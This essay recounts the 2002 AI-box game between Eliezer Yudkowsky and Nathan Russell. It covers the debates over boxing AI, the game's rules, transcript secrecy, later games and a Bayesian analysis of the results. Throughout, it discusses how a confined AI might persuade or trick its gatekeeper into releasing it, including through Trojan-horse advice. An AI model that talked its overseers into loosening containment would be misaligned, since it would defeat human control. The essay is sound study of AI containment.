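# The first AI-box game: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nathan Russell, March 2002

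## The dispute over sealed AI and the bet of March 2002

In March 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nathan Russell met in a private text chat to settle an argument about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a sealed computer, and Russell played its gatekeeper, the one person who could let it out. Russell had said beforehand that he found it hard to imagine any words that could make him let the AI out, but he did so during the chat.

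Yudkowsky called this an "AI-Box Experiment", after a proposal people had been making for years. Boxing an AI means running it on sealed hardware whose only link to the world is a narrow channel to its makers, typically a text terminal. Boxing is one kind of containment, which is any attempt to make an AI safe by limiting what it can reach or affect.

A box was attractive because it seemed to postpone the problem of proving that a very capable AI was safe, which nobody knew how to do in advance. The makers could build the AI first, talk to it, and open the box only once it had convinced them. Until then it could produce only text, which could not open the box by itself. On his web page about the game, Yudkowsky gives this argument to an invented speaker, Person1, who thinks the keeper's veto is enough because, whatever the AI writes, "I can always just say no." A second invented speaker,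 Person2, replies that a box might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, the term then used for one that thinks faster and better than any human, would make the keeper want to open the box.

### SL4 and Yudkowsky in 2002

The two men arranged their game on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the far future. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that Yudkowsky split it off from Extropians, an older list about radical future technology. The name stood for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know, and he wanted a place to discuss the most shocking material. The same member recalls that one big topic was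 whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually convinced the member.

Yudkowsky (2002) announced SL4's first live chat a month before the game, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. He described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over "rehashing the basics". So Russell was presumably no casual sceptic who thought the whole subject silly. The disagreement was about what to do with a transhuman AI once somebody had one.

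Yudkowsky signed his messages as a Research Fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked mainly on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose own goals are good for people. *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length treatment of the subject, came out in June 2001 as background to the institute's design guidelines. If a box were enough to keep an AI from doing harm, much of that design work could wait. Yudkowsky therefore had a professional interest in boxes not being enough, and nearly everything on record about the first game comes from him.

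### Earlier arguments against confinement

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had attacked confinement nine years before the game in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he answered the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Drexler agreed that superhuman minds were coming soon and were a threat, but he thought people could hold them inside rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced, and use it safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being shut in their houses with a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, they would come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

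The argument depends mostly on the difference in speed. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, a year of its thinking takes about half a minute on their clock, and a two-hour conversation would give it some 228 years to compose its side. Vinge regarded this as the mild case and called a mind that is only fast "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speed alone could account for greater intelligence, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

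Vinge says little about the masters in his thought experiment. They keep the prisoner for its useful advice, so they act on that advice and don't notice that doing so will also free the prisoner. Masters who never acted on the advice would be safe. The prisoner gets out without anyone deciding to free it, which differs from talking a suspicious keeper into opening the door. Vinge had an economic objection to Drexler's other option, building rules into the AI's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would leave the AI clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. Competition would surely work against boxed AIs too, though Vinge makes the point only about rules.

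The argument on the Extropians list moved closer to the one Yudkowsky would have with Russell. In a December 1999 message, *Re: purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky imagined himself facing a "mild transhuman" with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times as smart as he was. It ran on an isolated machine that could output only to a text terminal, and he began absolutely determined not to let it out. He wrote that this "might be a fair fight", but he was much less hopeful about his chances if the machine could talk to him and he did not simply take a sledgehammer to it. He had therefore pictured himself as the gatekeeper more than two years before he offered Russell the part.

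The following October, James Rogers argued on the same list that AI could be controlled. An AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else, so if other safeguards are not ready in time, its makers can put hard limits on its resources. Rogers thought a limited AI would still be extraordinarily useful, and would bring in enough money to start moving people off the planet before anyone released an unlimited one. Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, replied that physics was irrelevant. He set aside scenarios in which the AI hacks its way out with an LED and a ballpoint pen, because it had an easier way: "the AI could *convince* us to let it out." Fabulich expected it to succeed eventually, especially if its pleas reached a wider public. He found it hard to picture a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up for good while it begged for nothing more than a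 monitored web browser. An AI with no means of communicating at all would be "a giant space heater", he argued, and its owners might as well switch it off.

I think the space heater argument is the stronger half of Fabulich's message. The claim that the AI would "probably" succeed is a guess, but the dilemma follows from the box's purpose. People want the box so that they can get something out of it, and whatever comes out can also influence the people outside.

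SL4 subscribers discussed this in June 2001. One of them proposed visiting the AI for thirty minutes with a gun and no key, so that persuading the visitor would achieve nothing. Another answered that keeping a box shut is easy if the goal is never to open it, and that the hard part is deciding when to open it. He told a story in which one visitor comes out with stock tips worth a billion dollars and another with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks to leave, but soon the people it has helped are pleading for its release, and there is a crowd on the lawn. He deliberately gave the AI no special power over human minds, because some people doubted that such a power existed.

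A determined believer in boxes could accept most of this and still think a box would work. Vinge's prisoner needed masters who took its advice, Fabulich's needed a public, and the AI in the SL4 story needed years of good works, or at least a string of satisfied visitors. None of them had to persuade a single keeper, alone at a terminal, who had already decided to refuse. Russell thought he could be that keeper. No transhuman AI was available, but two people could still try out his claim because it was about what a human would do.

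### Russell's statement, the offer and the result

In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to SL4 on 6 July, Yudkowsky listed four messages from March as the record of the game with Russell. They are numbers 79, 83, 87 and 92 in that month's archive, close enough together to suggest that the whole episode went quickly. The wording of what each man said and the terms of the game come from Yudkowsky's later accounts. His page of July 2002 describes the private channel, the length and the stake, and his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) contains the fullest version of the exchange. These accounts give no information about Russell beyond his name and the part he played.

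In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, the game began with "the Nth time" that someone suggested building an AI and keeping it isolated in the computer, where it could do no harm. He gave the standard reply that humans are not secure systems and a superintelligence would simply persuade them. The other man said he found it "hard to imagine ANY possible combination of words" from any being that would make him go against something he had "really strongly resolved to believe in advance". Yudkowsky does not name him in the essay, but the gatekeeper in this first game was Russell.

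That sentence is the only record of Russell's confidence, and it is weaker than it may sound. Russell said only that he couldn't imagine words that would change a belief he had firmly fixed beforehand, not that no such words existed. There is no record of him giving a probability, and he could as easily have said the same thing if he thought his chance of giving in was one in ten as if he thought it was one in a thousand. Even the wording may not be Russell's, since Yudkowsky introduces it with "as they usually do" and may have been giving him a line he had heard from several people.

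The stronger statement that there is "no chance" of persuasion comes from Person1, a composite, in the dialogue on Yudkowsky's page. Person1 also says he cannot imagine anything "even a transhuman" could say, which is closer to what Yudkowsky reports from the gatekeeper of the second game, in July 2002, than to anything he attributes to Russell.

Yudkowsky thought the inference behind such statements was bad no matter who made it. He wrote in the 2008 essay that when people cannot think of an argument that would convince them, their brain has run a search that "hasn't yet turned up a path". That does not mean no path exists. The point seems right, but it gives no reason to think that a path does exist, or that a human opponent could find it in an evening.

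This time, instead of repeating the argument, Yudkowsky proposed that they try it. The terms were short:

- They would meet in a private chat channel, with Yudkowsky as the AI and Russell as the gatekeeper.
- They would talk for at least two hours.
- If Russell kept the AI in the box throughout, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 through PayPal. Yudkowsky later called this sum the AI player's handicap.
- Neither would reveal what went on in the conversation. Yudkowsky wanted no future defender of boxing to read it and say that he would have done it differently.
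- Russell could "resolve to believe whatever you like, as strongly as you like", and as far in advance as he liked.

Russell had said that a firm enough resolution would hold, so with the last of these Yudkowsky let him make it as firm as he pleased. By Yudkowsky's account, the players agreed on no rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum, and he wrote the detailed protocol only in July, after the second game.

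The bet was one-sided because Russell staked nothing. Letting the AI out meant forgoing $10 and losing an argument in front of a mailing list. The money was a small incentive to refuse, and he had no material reason to give in. Yudkowsky later suggested an even bet as a way to make the game harder for the AI player.

Russell let the AI out. Yudkowsky's 2008 report of the outcome was only "Did I win? Why yes, I did." People on the list seem to have accepted the result at the time. According to Yudkowsky, the next gatekeeper began by recalling that Russell had released the AI, and objected only that this "doesn't constitute a proof".

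### Why Yudkowsky played

Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* in July 2002 that various people had been saying they would build an AI and keep it sealed until it convinced them that it was Friendly. He had objected that it could influence the minds of the people around it whatever the digital or physical security. They answered that they could not imagine being convinced against their will. His public reason for the game was "to show that they are wrong".

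Yudkowsky focused on the human gatekeeper because every box design has one. Colin Hales had objected on SL4 that an AI able to understand its gatekeeper well enough to argue its way out would never have been confined in the first place, presumably because it could not have learned so much about people from inside. Yudkowsky (2002), replying to Hales on 7 July, mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or an AI that learns about the outside world before going into the box. He thought all of these proposals were "moot" if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. A clear demonstration would indeed save the effort of arguing against each design, but a private conversation with one gatekeeper is only a modest start toward one.

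Yudkowsky gave a more personal reason in 2008, after a reader remarked that anyone with a general power to make people do things could easily find donors for the Singularity Institute. He answered that he had ethics, and that part of the real reason for the original game was that he thought he had an ability he "could never test in real life". He had been refraining from using it, and wanted to know whether he was making a real sacrifice or just overestimating himself. A game with $10 at stake, in which the other player had agreed to resist, seemed to let him try his hardest without doing harm. He later doubted this, because he thought the other players probably had not understood what they were agreeing to.

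## The rules and the undisclosed transcript

Russell did not play under the July 2002 protocol that later players and critics of the AI-box game usually work from. He and David McFadzean, Yudkowsky's second opponent, had agreed only to secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after both games and announced it to SL4 on 6 July as a "suggested protocol" that drew on his experience of them.

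Yudkowsky lists separate rules for the AI player and the gatekeeper on his page about the game. He reports that he voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both early games, but that he had not specified the gatekeeper's rules and wished he had. A gatekeeper may have done something those rules would have forbidden, or Yudkowsky may only have noticed afterwards that one could have.

| Matter | First game, March 2002 | July 2002 protocol |
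|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Neither player reveals the conversation | The same, unless both players consent |
| Length | At least two hours | At least the minimum that the players set beforehand |
| Real-world bribes and threats | No agreed rule; Yudkowsky says he kept the later one | The AI player may not use them |
| What counts as release | No agreed rule; Yudkowsky says he kept the later one | The gatekeeper must free the AI voluntarily |
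| Gatekeeper's conduct | No agreed rule beyond the two hours | The gatekeeper must stay engaged but may refuse on any ground |
| Simulated tests of the AI | No agreed rule | The AI player supplies the results |
| Disputes about the rules | No agreed rule | The gatekeeper decides |

Russell therefore had more freedom than later gatekeepers. He had to spend two hours in the chat, but he could have made demands that no human opponent could meet and used the failure as his reason to refuse. Yudkowsky also had more freedom, because only his own restraint kept him from offering Russell money. His word is the only evidence that he held back.

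### What the July rules are for

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol to test the claim that even a real transhuman AI could not persuade a gatekeeper who had made up his mind. Most of the rules block ways a game could end without testing that claim.

The AI may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but the rules ban real-world incentives, so the person playing the AI may not offer the other player $100 to lose. The handicap is the only money at stake. Without the ban, the AI player could outbid it, which in March would have cost a little over $10. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a report of a much later game under slightly different rules, Datawitch takes the ban to cover threats of physical harm as well.

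The gatekeeper also has to free the AI knowingly and voluntarily. If the AI player tricks him into typing the words of release in answer to some other question, the AI stays in. It also stays in if he accepts something that a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device. Vinge's prisoner would therefore lose this game, because it gets free by giving helpful advice that incidentally releases it. This rule makes escape harder for the AI player than it would be for an actual AI. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which such a Trojan Horse gift counts as a win and a third party reads the chat to decide whether one got through, but he warned that the players would need a lot more time.

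The gatekeeper's main duty is to keep talking. He may not turn away from the screen and listen to music until the time runs out. Otherwise he can resist however he likes, whether by using good or bad arguments, refusing outright or stepping out of character. The AI player cannot lose before the minimum time is up. Yudkowsky told Hal Finney, a subscriber who doubted how committed the gatekeepers had been, that the gatekeeper has to listen for two hours but the AI can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing. McFadzean's game lasted about four hours.

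A real keeper could get up and leave, so this rule gives the AI player an advantage that a boxed AI might not have. A fair defence of the rule is that a keeper who never listens gets no use out of the AI, and Fabulich's space heater argument applies. But a real keeper could listen for ten minutes and then pass the terminal to a colleague, and the protocol has no equivalent.

The rule on tests concedes more. If the gatekeeper wants to examine the AI's code, the AI player decides what the examination finds. Otherwise the gatekeeper could end the argument at once by announcing that he had inspected the code and found the AI hostile. But many people wanted a box so that they could test the AI inside it. Letting the AI player decide the results in effect assumes that the AI can pass any test its makers think of. That may be right for a transhuman AI, but it is part of what the two sides disagree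 about. The gatekeeper is protected because he can ignore the results.

Two of Yudkowsky's examples show how these rules fit together. Suppose the gatekeeper types that he will not release the AI unless it gives him a cure for cancer. The AI player replies "Okay, here's a cure for cancer", and both players then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants to see a trial first, the AI player says how the trial went. The gatekeeper then asks for a week to think it over. The AI player answers that the test has skipped ahead one week and says hello again, so the week passes in the story without either player having to wait.

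The gatekeeper can still refuse to open the box after receiving the cure he set as his condition, and he needs no reason for changing his mind. The AI player also does not win if the recipe for the cure contained something that would have let a real AI escape. The AI player has only stopped the gatekeeper from citing the lack of a cure or letting the week's delay use up the game's time.

### Whether the AI player can simply declare victory

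In a 2011 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *About the AI-Box experiment*, Timwi complained that the cancer-cure rule lets the AI player win within seconds. If the AI can provide a cure just by announcing one, it can also announce a text that will fire the right neurons in the gatekeeper's brain to convince him that he must let it out. Both players would then have to assume that the AI had provided such a text. In Timwi's view, the rules defined the AI as able to beat the test, so nobody learned anything when it did.

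The commenter Oscar_Cunningham replied that a more precise rule would let the AI produce only what both players agree it could produce. A gatekeeper who doubts that any AI can take over his mind would not agree that it could produce such a text, so the AI player would have to persuade him in the ordinary way. Another commenter pointed out that the gatekeeper doesn't have to read the text.

The July rules seem to hold up against Timwi's complaint even without Oscar_Cunningham's amendment. Under them, the AI player decides what the AI has supplied, but the gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI and can refuse for any reason or none. The AI player therefore can't secure release by announcing that the gatekeeper is now convinced. Timwi was right that the wording is loose, and the game would be silly if both players read it his way. But his complaint cannot explain Russell's decision, because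 the cancer-cure example comes from the rules for gatekeepers, which nobody had written in March.

Timwi's other complaint, which is more relevant to the first game, was that Yudkowsky had shown only that he could get someone to post a message announcing the AI's release, and that a person, unlike a boxed AI, can threaten to act in the real world if he doesn't get his way. JGWeissman answered that Timwi had misunderstood the rules, which forbid real-world considerations. That is a good answer for any game under the July protocol, but it applies to Russell's game only if Yudkowsky was already following the rule before he wrote it down.

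### A test and a fair game

The game is badly unbalanced by ordinary standards, since the gatekeeper can win by typing "no" for two hours. Two days after the protocol appeared, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish subscriber to SL4, suggested something closer to a normal game. It would be a role-playing scenario with a committee of gatekeepers or an audience, and its setting would give the gatekeeper stronger reasons to keep the AI in. The humans could sit together in a room while the AI spoke to them through a computer link. Sandberg thought of trying it with his own gaming group but worried that they would be too easy to persuade, because they had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

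Yudkowsky was interested, but asked Sandberg to say clearly that it was role-playing when he reported the result. He thought a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance of winning, and should probably allow the AI to escape by a Trojan Horse. The experiment, by contrast, was an attempt to answer a question, and finding that the AI's side had no chance would have been a fair answer. The protocol has a similar passage about fairness, which describes the players as trying to resolve "a disputed question".

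This deals with the worry about balance. If Russell had typed "no" for two hours and collected his $10, the boxing side would have had its evidence, and complaining that Yudkowsky never stood a chance would have been pointless. But Yudkowsky's reply didn't address Sandberg's proposal for a committee, which is a separate issue from fairness between players. The builders of a real box would have to choose between one gatekeeper and several, and a game with a single gatekeeper tests only one of those choices.

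### Why the conversation is secret

In July 2002, Zero Powers, another SL4 subscriber, asked whether the list could now see the conversations. Yudkowsky replied that they were still secret and that this was "part of the point". He repeated his worry from March about readers who would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He added that they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

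This argument has some merit. Someone reading a transcript sees one way out of the box and can prepare for it, but an actual AI could use another. The reader also knows the outcome from the start and hasn't spent two hours arguing with someone who badly wants to win. Secrecy leaves outsiders roughly where Russell was before the game, unable to imagine what could work, although they have been told that something did.

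Yudkowsky's prediction that readers would say "I wouldn't have been convinced" also came true at least once. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gave an account of a different game, and the top comment recalled his objection to publishing, then continued, "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here". The commenter added that this assumed he was worried about the AI being unfriendly. He may well have been right about himself. Yudkowsky treats this reaction as a mistake, but some gatekeepers surely do give in too easily, and a reader who notices this has found a real fault in the test.

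Players of later games have also kept transcripts secret for privacy. In the discussion under Datawitch's report, one of the two players wrote that the conversation contained many things they would not want on a public site, and that it would have gone differently if they had expected an audience. A second commenter thought that publication would give the gatekeeper a huge incentive to hold out, to avoid becoming known as the sucker who let the AI out. That would change the game, but not obviously for the worse, since the keeper of a real AI would also have a reputation to lose.

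Because the transcript is secret, nobody outside the chat can check what changed Russell's mind. It might have been something a boxed AI could say to a real keeper, or something that worked only because both men knew it was a game. These possibilities have very different implications for boxing. Secrecy also keeps the conversation from people who train gatekeepers. They could make the most practical use of it, since they would want trainees to study how earlier gatekeepers lost.

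No one can check that the players kept to the rules. A commenter on Datawitch's post argued that because the conversations are secret, a gatekeeper's statement that he let the AI out is rather weak evidence that he did. The gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or agreed to pretend because he wanted people to take the danger of AI seriously. A transcript would not rule this out, but it would give outsiders a chance to notice it.

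Michael Wiik had raised a version of this worry on SL4 the day after the protocol appeared. He called the whole thing "ridiculous" and asked what such games would prove if the person playing the AI lied, since "the first lie could be agreement to the protocol". Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper sends an email announcing that he let it out. The AI player therefore cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and "if you can get consent, that shows something in itself". Yudkowsky answered the question of what the game proves with his public reason for playing, which was to show the defenders of boxing that they were wrong.

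The first half of this is a decent reply to Wiik, since a gatekeeper who feels cheated can decline to send the email. It works less well if the two players cheat together, because the gatekeeper has then agreed to the cheating. If a gatekeeper agreed to take money and announce a release, the result would show only how much that person would charge to send an email. The reply also assumes a protocol for the gatekeeper to enforce, and in March there was none.

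Deliberate fraud seems unlikely. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on the forum of a role-playing game, a self-described scientist asked why he should believe that anyone had played the games at all. Sandberg, posting as "Arenamontanus", answered that he knew some of the people involved and that they were "very sincere". They might be wrong or biased, he wrote, but he had a hard time believing that Yudkowsky would make it up. He agreed with the sceptic about method, however, and said that somebody ought to do the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. He added that the secrecy "obviously should go", perhaps with the sensitive parts blacked out. Sandberg was sympathetic to the conclusion and willing to vouch for the players, so his wish to drop the secrecy carries some weight.

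The protocol allows disclosure if both players consent. The commenter who worried about bribes suggested partial disclosure, in which a trusted third party would read the log and report only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had offered a real-world reward or whether the gatekeeper had given in to help publicize AI safety. This would protect the players' privacy and give readers no argument to criticize. Readers would still have to trust the third party, but that person would have no stake in the result.

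Yudkowsky has given one hint about his method. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he says that users of the technology site Hacker News voted a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky" onto its front page, and he felt obliged to tell them something. He told them that there was "no super-clever special trick" and that he "just did it the hard way". He adds in the essay that he did not bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment. His denial of a special trick seems to conflict with his remark to Zero Powers in 2002 that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as if a single secret gave full control of any person, but that remark was presumably a joke.

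If we believe Yudkowsky, the hint makes it less likely that Russell fell for a loophole in the loose terms of the March game. When JGWeissman quoted it to Timwi in 2011, another commenter, XiXiDu, replied that having to trust Yudkowsky's assurances was his main problem with the whole test. Yudkowsky gave the hint after he had faced several gatekeepers, and it describes his play in general, with no details of the game with Russell.

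## What one game shows and what repeat games add

The first game was one conversation between two people. If both men played honestly, it refutes the claim that no human could persuade a confident gatekeeper to let the AI out, but it gives very little evidence about how often that would happen. The public record would look the same whether Russell was the one gatekeeper in a hundred who would give in or Yudkowsky could have beaten nearly anyone on SL4.

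On his page about the game, Yudkowsky concedes that he sometimes calls it an experiment but describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He did not claim a success rate, and he leaves readers to decide whether anecdotes are better than nothing.

### How committed the gatekeepers were

It is also unclear how much Russell wanted to keep the AI in. Hal Finney wrote to SL4 on 8 July 2002 that he would never have believed that people who seemed firmly committed could change their minds after two hours of talk. He was impressed, and thought a superintelligence should do far better. But he wondered whether the gatekeepers had been as committed as they said. He wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted the AI in the box at all.

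This seems a fair doubt about Russell, since a person can be sure of winning an argument without caring much about the outcome. A gatekeeper who has never worked out why the AI should stay in can say little against the first decent reason for letting it out.

Finney suggested a public conversation with the gatekeeper before the game. Other people would question him about his reasons and offer him better ones. Everyone could read the transcript, though the game itself could stay secret. If he then released the AI, readers would know how strong a conviction the AI player had overcome. Yudkowsky replied the same afternoon that this was "a very interesting point" and that he would suggest it next time. He added the proposal to his page, but *Shut up and do the impossible!* mentions no such conversation before any of his three later games.

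An interview would probably strengthen a gatekeeper's commitment as well as reveal it, since he would have defended his reasons to people who would later hear the result. That would make the game harder for the AI player. It would also make it more realistic, because anyone building a real box would presumably want a keeper who had thought about the job.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played as the AI five times. He reported the last three games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* but didn't name his opponents. Their names come from later discussion on LessWrong.

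| Gatekeeper | Date | Money at stake | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $10 if the AI stays in | At least two hours | Released |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $20 if the AI stays in | About four hours | Released |
| Carl Shulman | By 2008 | Thousands of dollars if the AI gets out | At least two hours | Released |
| Russell Wallace | By 2008 | Thousands of dollars if the AI gets out | At least two hours | Not released |
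| D. Alex | By 2008 | Thousands of dollars if the AI gets out | At least two hours | Not released |

After the second game, the stakes grew and gatekeepers began risking their own money. Russell had only a $10 prize to lose. The later games began with people offering to pay Yudkowsky if he could get out, and he gives $5,000 as an example of an offer. He checked beforehand that the players could afford to lose the money.

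Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes but lost two of the three with large ones. The natural reading is that people stop being persuadable when they have something to lose, and Shulman's explanation of why he lost the other large-stakes game fits this. He says he went in intending to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. He thinks Yudkowsky could not have beaten anyone with a real motive outside the game, whether money or status, and that winning their game made Yudkowsky overconfident about the next two.

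Five games are too few to establish this. Suppose that money made no difference and that three of the five gatekeepers were going to release the AI anyway. The chance that both of the small-stakes gatekeepers would be among those three is 3 in 10, so the pattern could easily be luck. If we count Shulman as a third player because he had nothing at stake, the three low-stakes players are exactly the three who released the AI, and the chance of that falls to 1 in 10. But we would be choosing that grouping after seeing the results.

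The kind of player changed too. Yudkowsky's original policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and said they could not imagine how one would persuade them. He relaxed this for the paid games, where the players, he wrote, "were just curious" and did not seem sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail. They gave in less often than the earlier players, though one might expect curious people to give in more easily than convinced ones. This somewhat supports the view that money mattered, but people who hold a strong position and like arguing for it may also be easier opponents than people who just want to see what happens.

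It is hard to predict from the paid games how stakes would affect the keeper of a real box. A real keeper would have far more to fear than the loss of $5,000, which would make him more careful. But he would also have a reason to open the box, because he would have far more to gain if the AI turned out to be friendly. The gatekeepers in the paid games gained nothing by opening the box except the end of the conversation.

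Yudkowsky stopped after the two losses, for reasons that had little to do with whether the games were informative. He wrote that he had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, that it wrecked him for that day and the next, and that "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He later added that going all-out against someone meant practising abilities he did not think he should be practising. He also doubted whether the other players had understood what they were agreeing to.

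### What the results do to an estimate

A short calculation shows how much these results should change an estimate of the release rate, the share of games in which the gatekeeper would let the AI out over a long run of similar games. Nobody knows this rate, so we start with a prior, a spread of belief over all its possible values. We then use the results to shift belief toward the values that made those results more likely.

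The beta distribution is a convenient prior for this purpose. It has two settings, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). To update it, we add the number of releases to *a* and the number of refusals to *b*, so after *r* releases in *n* games the mean is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

A sceptic who expects about one release in a hundred games could have a Beta(1, 99) prior. Russell's release raises the sceptic's mean estimate of the release rate from 1/100 to 2/101, or about 2%, and all five games raise it to 4/105, or about 3.8%. Someone who considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely has a Beta(1, 1) prior. That person's mean estimate is 2/3 after Russell's game and 4/7 after all five.

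| Starting belief | Mean before any game | After Russell's release | After three releases in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2% | 3.8% |
| No idea, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| 99% sceptic, 1% no idea | 1.5% | 24% | 55% |

Two people can thus look at the same five games and reach estimates of 3.8% and 57%, almost entirely because they started with different beliefs. The sceptic's prior carries as much weight as a hundred earlier games, so five more change the sceptic's estimate only a little.

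The last row of the table is for someone who mostly agrees with the sceptic but allows a 1% chance that the sceptic is wrong and any release rate is possible. The probability of a release in the first game was 1 in 100 if the sceptic is right and 1 in 2 if any rate is possible. Because the second probability is fifty times the first, one release raises the weight on "no idea" from 1% to about 34%, and the mean to 24%. The sceptic's 2% therefore depends on being very sure of the prior, and it is not obvious how anyone could have been that sure in 2002, when nobody had played the game.

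In the comments on Datawitch's post *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one reader suggested that prisoners and prison staff play much the same game all the time, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. Another commenter disputed that escapes are so rare. The comparison gives some reason for a low prior on the AI winning, but prison officers do not have to listen to one inmate for two hours, and they can lose their jobs.

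The calculation also treats the five games as repeated draws at a single rate, even though the stakes and the type of player both changed. Yudkowsky played the AI each time, so the calculation estimates, at best, how often he could get out against people who had volunteered to face him. It also assumes that every reported release happened.

### Games by other players

Other people have played the AI, which should help separate the effect of the game from Yudkowsky's personal ability. Justin Corwin has played the largest set of these games. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* entry, he ran 26 trials with no time limit and approached the subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. The entry gives no count of the results, only that both men got out on "many - but not all - occasions". Since that phrase includes Yudkowsky's three out of five, Corwin's results could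 fall anywhere in a wide range.

Corwin's method of approaching players himself has an advantage, because people who seek out a famous AI player may want to see him win or to beat him themselves, and neither type resembles someone whose employer has put him in charge of a box. But the people Corwin approached had not necessarily claimed that they could keep an AI in, so persuading them may show less about confident gatekeepers. The lack of a time limit could help either side, since the wiki's description doesn't include a requirement that the gatekeeper stay for two hours.

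Tuxedage, a LessWrong user who played the AI several times, reported two defeats in a 2013 post. One was against a gatekeeper called Alexei, who held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. The stakes were $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won, with the winnings going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At the end of 2013, Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses across all games, close to Yudkowsky's record.

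Datawitch's game in 2024 is the closest of these to Russell's. Datawitch was so sure of winning that the game at first seemed a waste of two hours. Datawitch judged Ra, who played the AI, to be somewhat smarter than average but not a superintelligence. After about four hours Datawitch released the AI, and part of Datawitch "still can't believe it". The players had no money at stake. Datawitch is a well-paid software engineer to whom the usual $20 meant nothing, and Ra could not easily have offered enough to matter. They also live together, so Ra already knew a good deal about Datawitch.

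This shows that Yudkowsky is not the only person who can win as the AI, and that a gatekeeper can be extremely confident and still lose. It does little to answer Finney, since Datawitch admits to not having prepared. However, Datawitch insisted on having played to win once the game started.

Several readers responded that they would not have lost. One offered to play as gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, staking between $10,000 and $100,000 against a tenth as much from the AI player. An AI player with better than a 1 in 11 chance of getting out would profit from this bet on average. The reader predicted that nobody would accept, and suspected that gatekeepers who lose "do not take the experiment seriously enough". At least one other reader offered similar odds. The offers are evidence that these readers were confident. Datawitch was confident too, but had not bet $10,000 on the outcome.

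### Other explanations of the releases

The readers' suspicion is one of several explanations that would make a release less significant than it seems. The easiest to support is selective reporting. If fifty pairs of people play and only the one pair whose gatekeeper gives in writes a post, everyone else sees one game and one release. One commenter on Datawitch's post raised this possibility after winning as gatekeeper and finding the result too predictable to report. Another recalled winning "with ease" in about 2015.

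Yudkowsky's own page has a version of this problem. It still lists only the two games he won in 2002, because he never got around to adding the later three. Anyone who read only that page would think he had never lost. But he disclosed both defeats in 2008, and other AI players, including Tuxedage, have published theirs. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, the AI player describes devising a new strategy and losing with it to a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil. So the public record includes many failures, although it probably still underrepresents them.

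Selective reporting does little to explain why Russell in particular let the AI out. It can exaggerate how often gatekeepers give in without causing any of them to do so, and it could account for the first game only if Yudkowsky had played and hidden earlier ones. The July protocol later advised players to announce the game and the handicap on a public forum in advance, which makes a defeat harder to hide. One person who followed Yudkowsky's work remembers hearing about the games before Yudkowsky had played any, and predicting with high confidence that nobody would let him out.

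Collusion would explain away the release. A sceptical commenter named Garret imagined the AI player sending the gatekeeper $500 and promising another $500 for announcing a release. He thought this was overwhelmingly the more probable explanation from a strictly Bayesian point of view. His reasoning has some merit. Someone who initially gives honest persuasion and a staged result a 1% chance each should consider them equally likely once a release is announced. Someone more confident that no gatekeeper would give in has more reason to suspect fraud.

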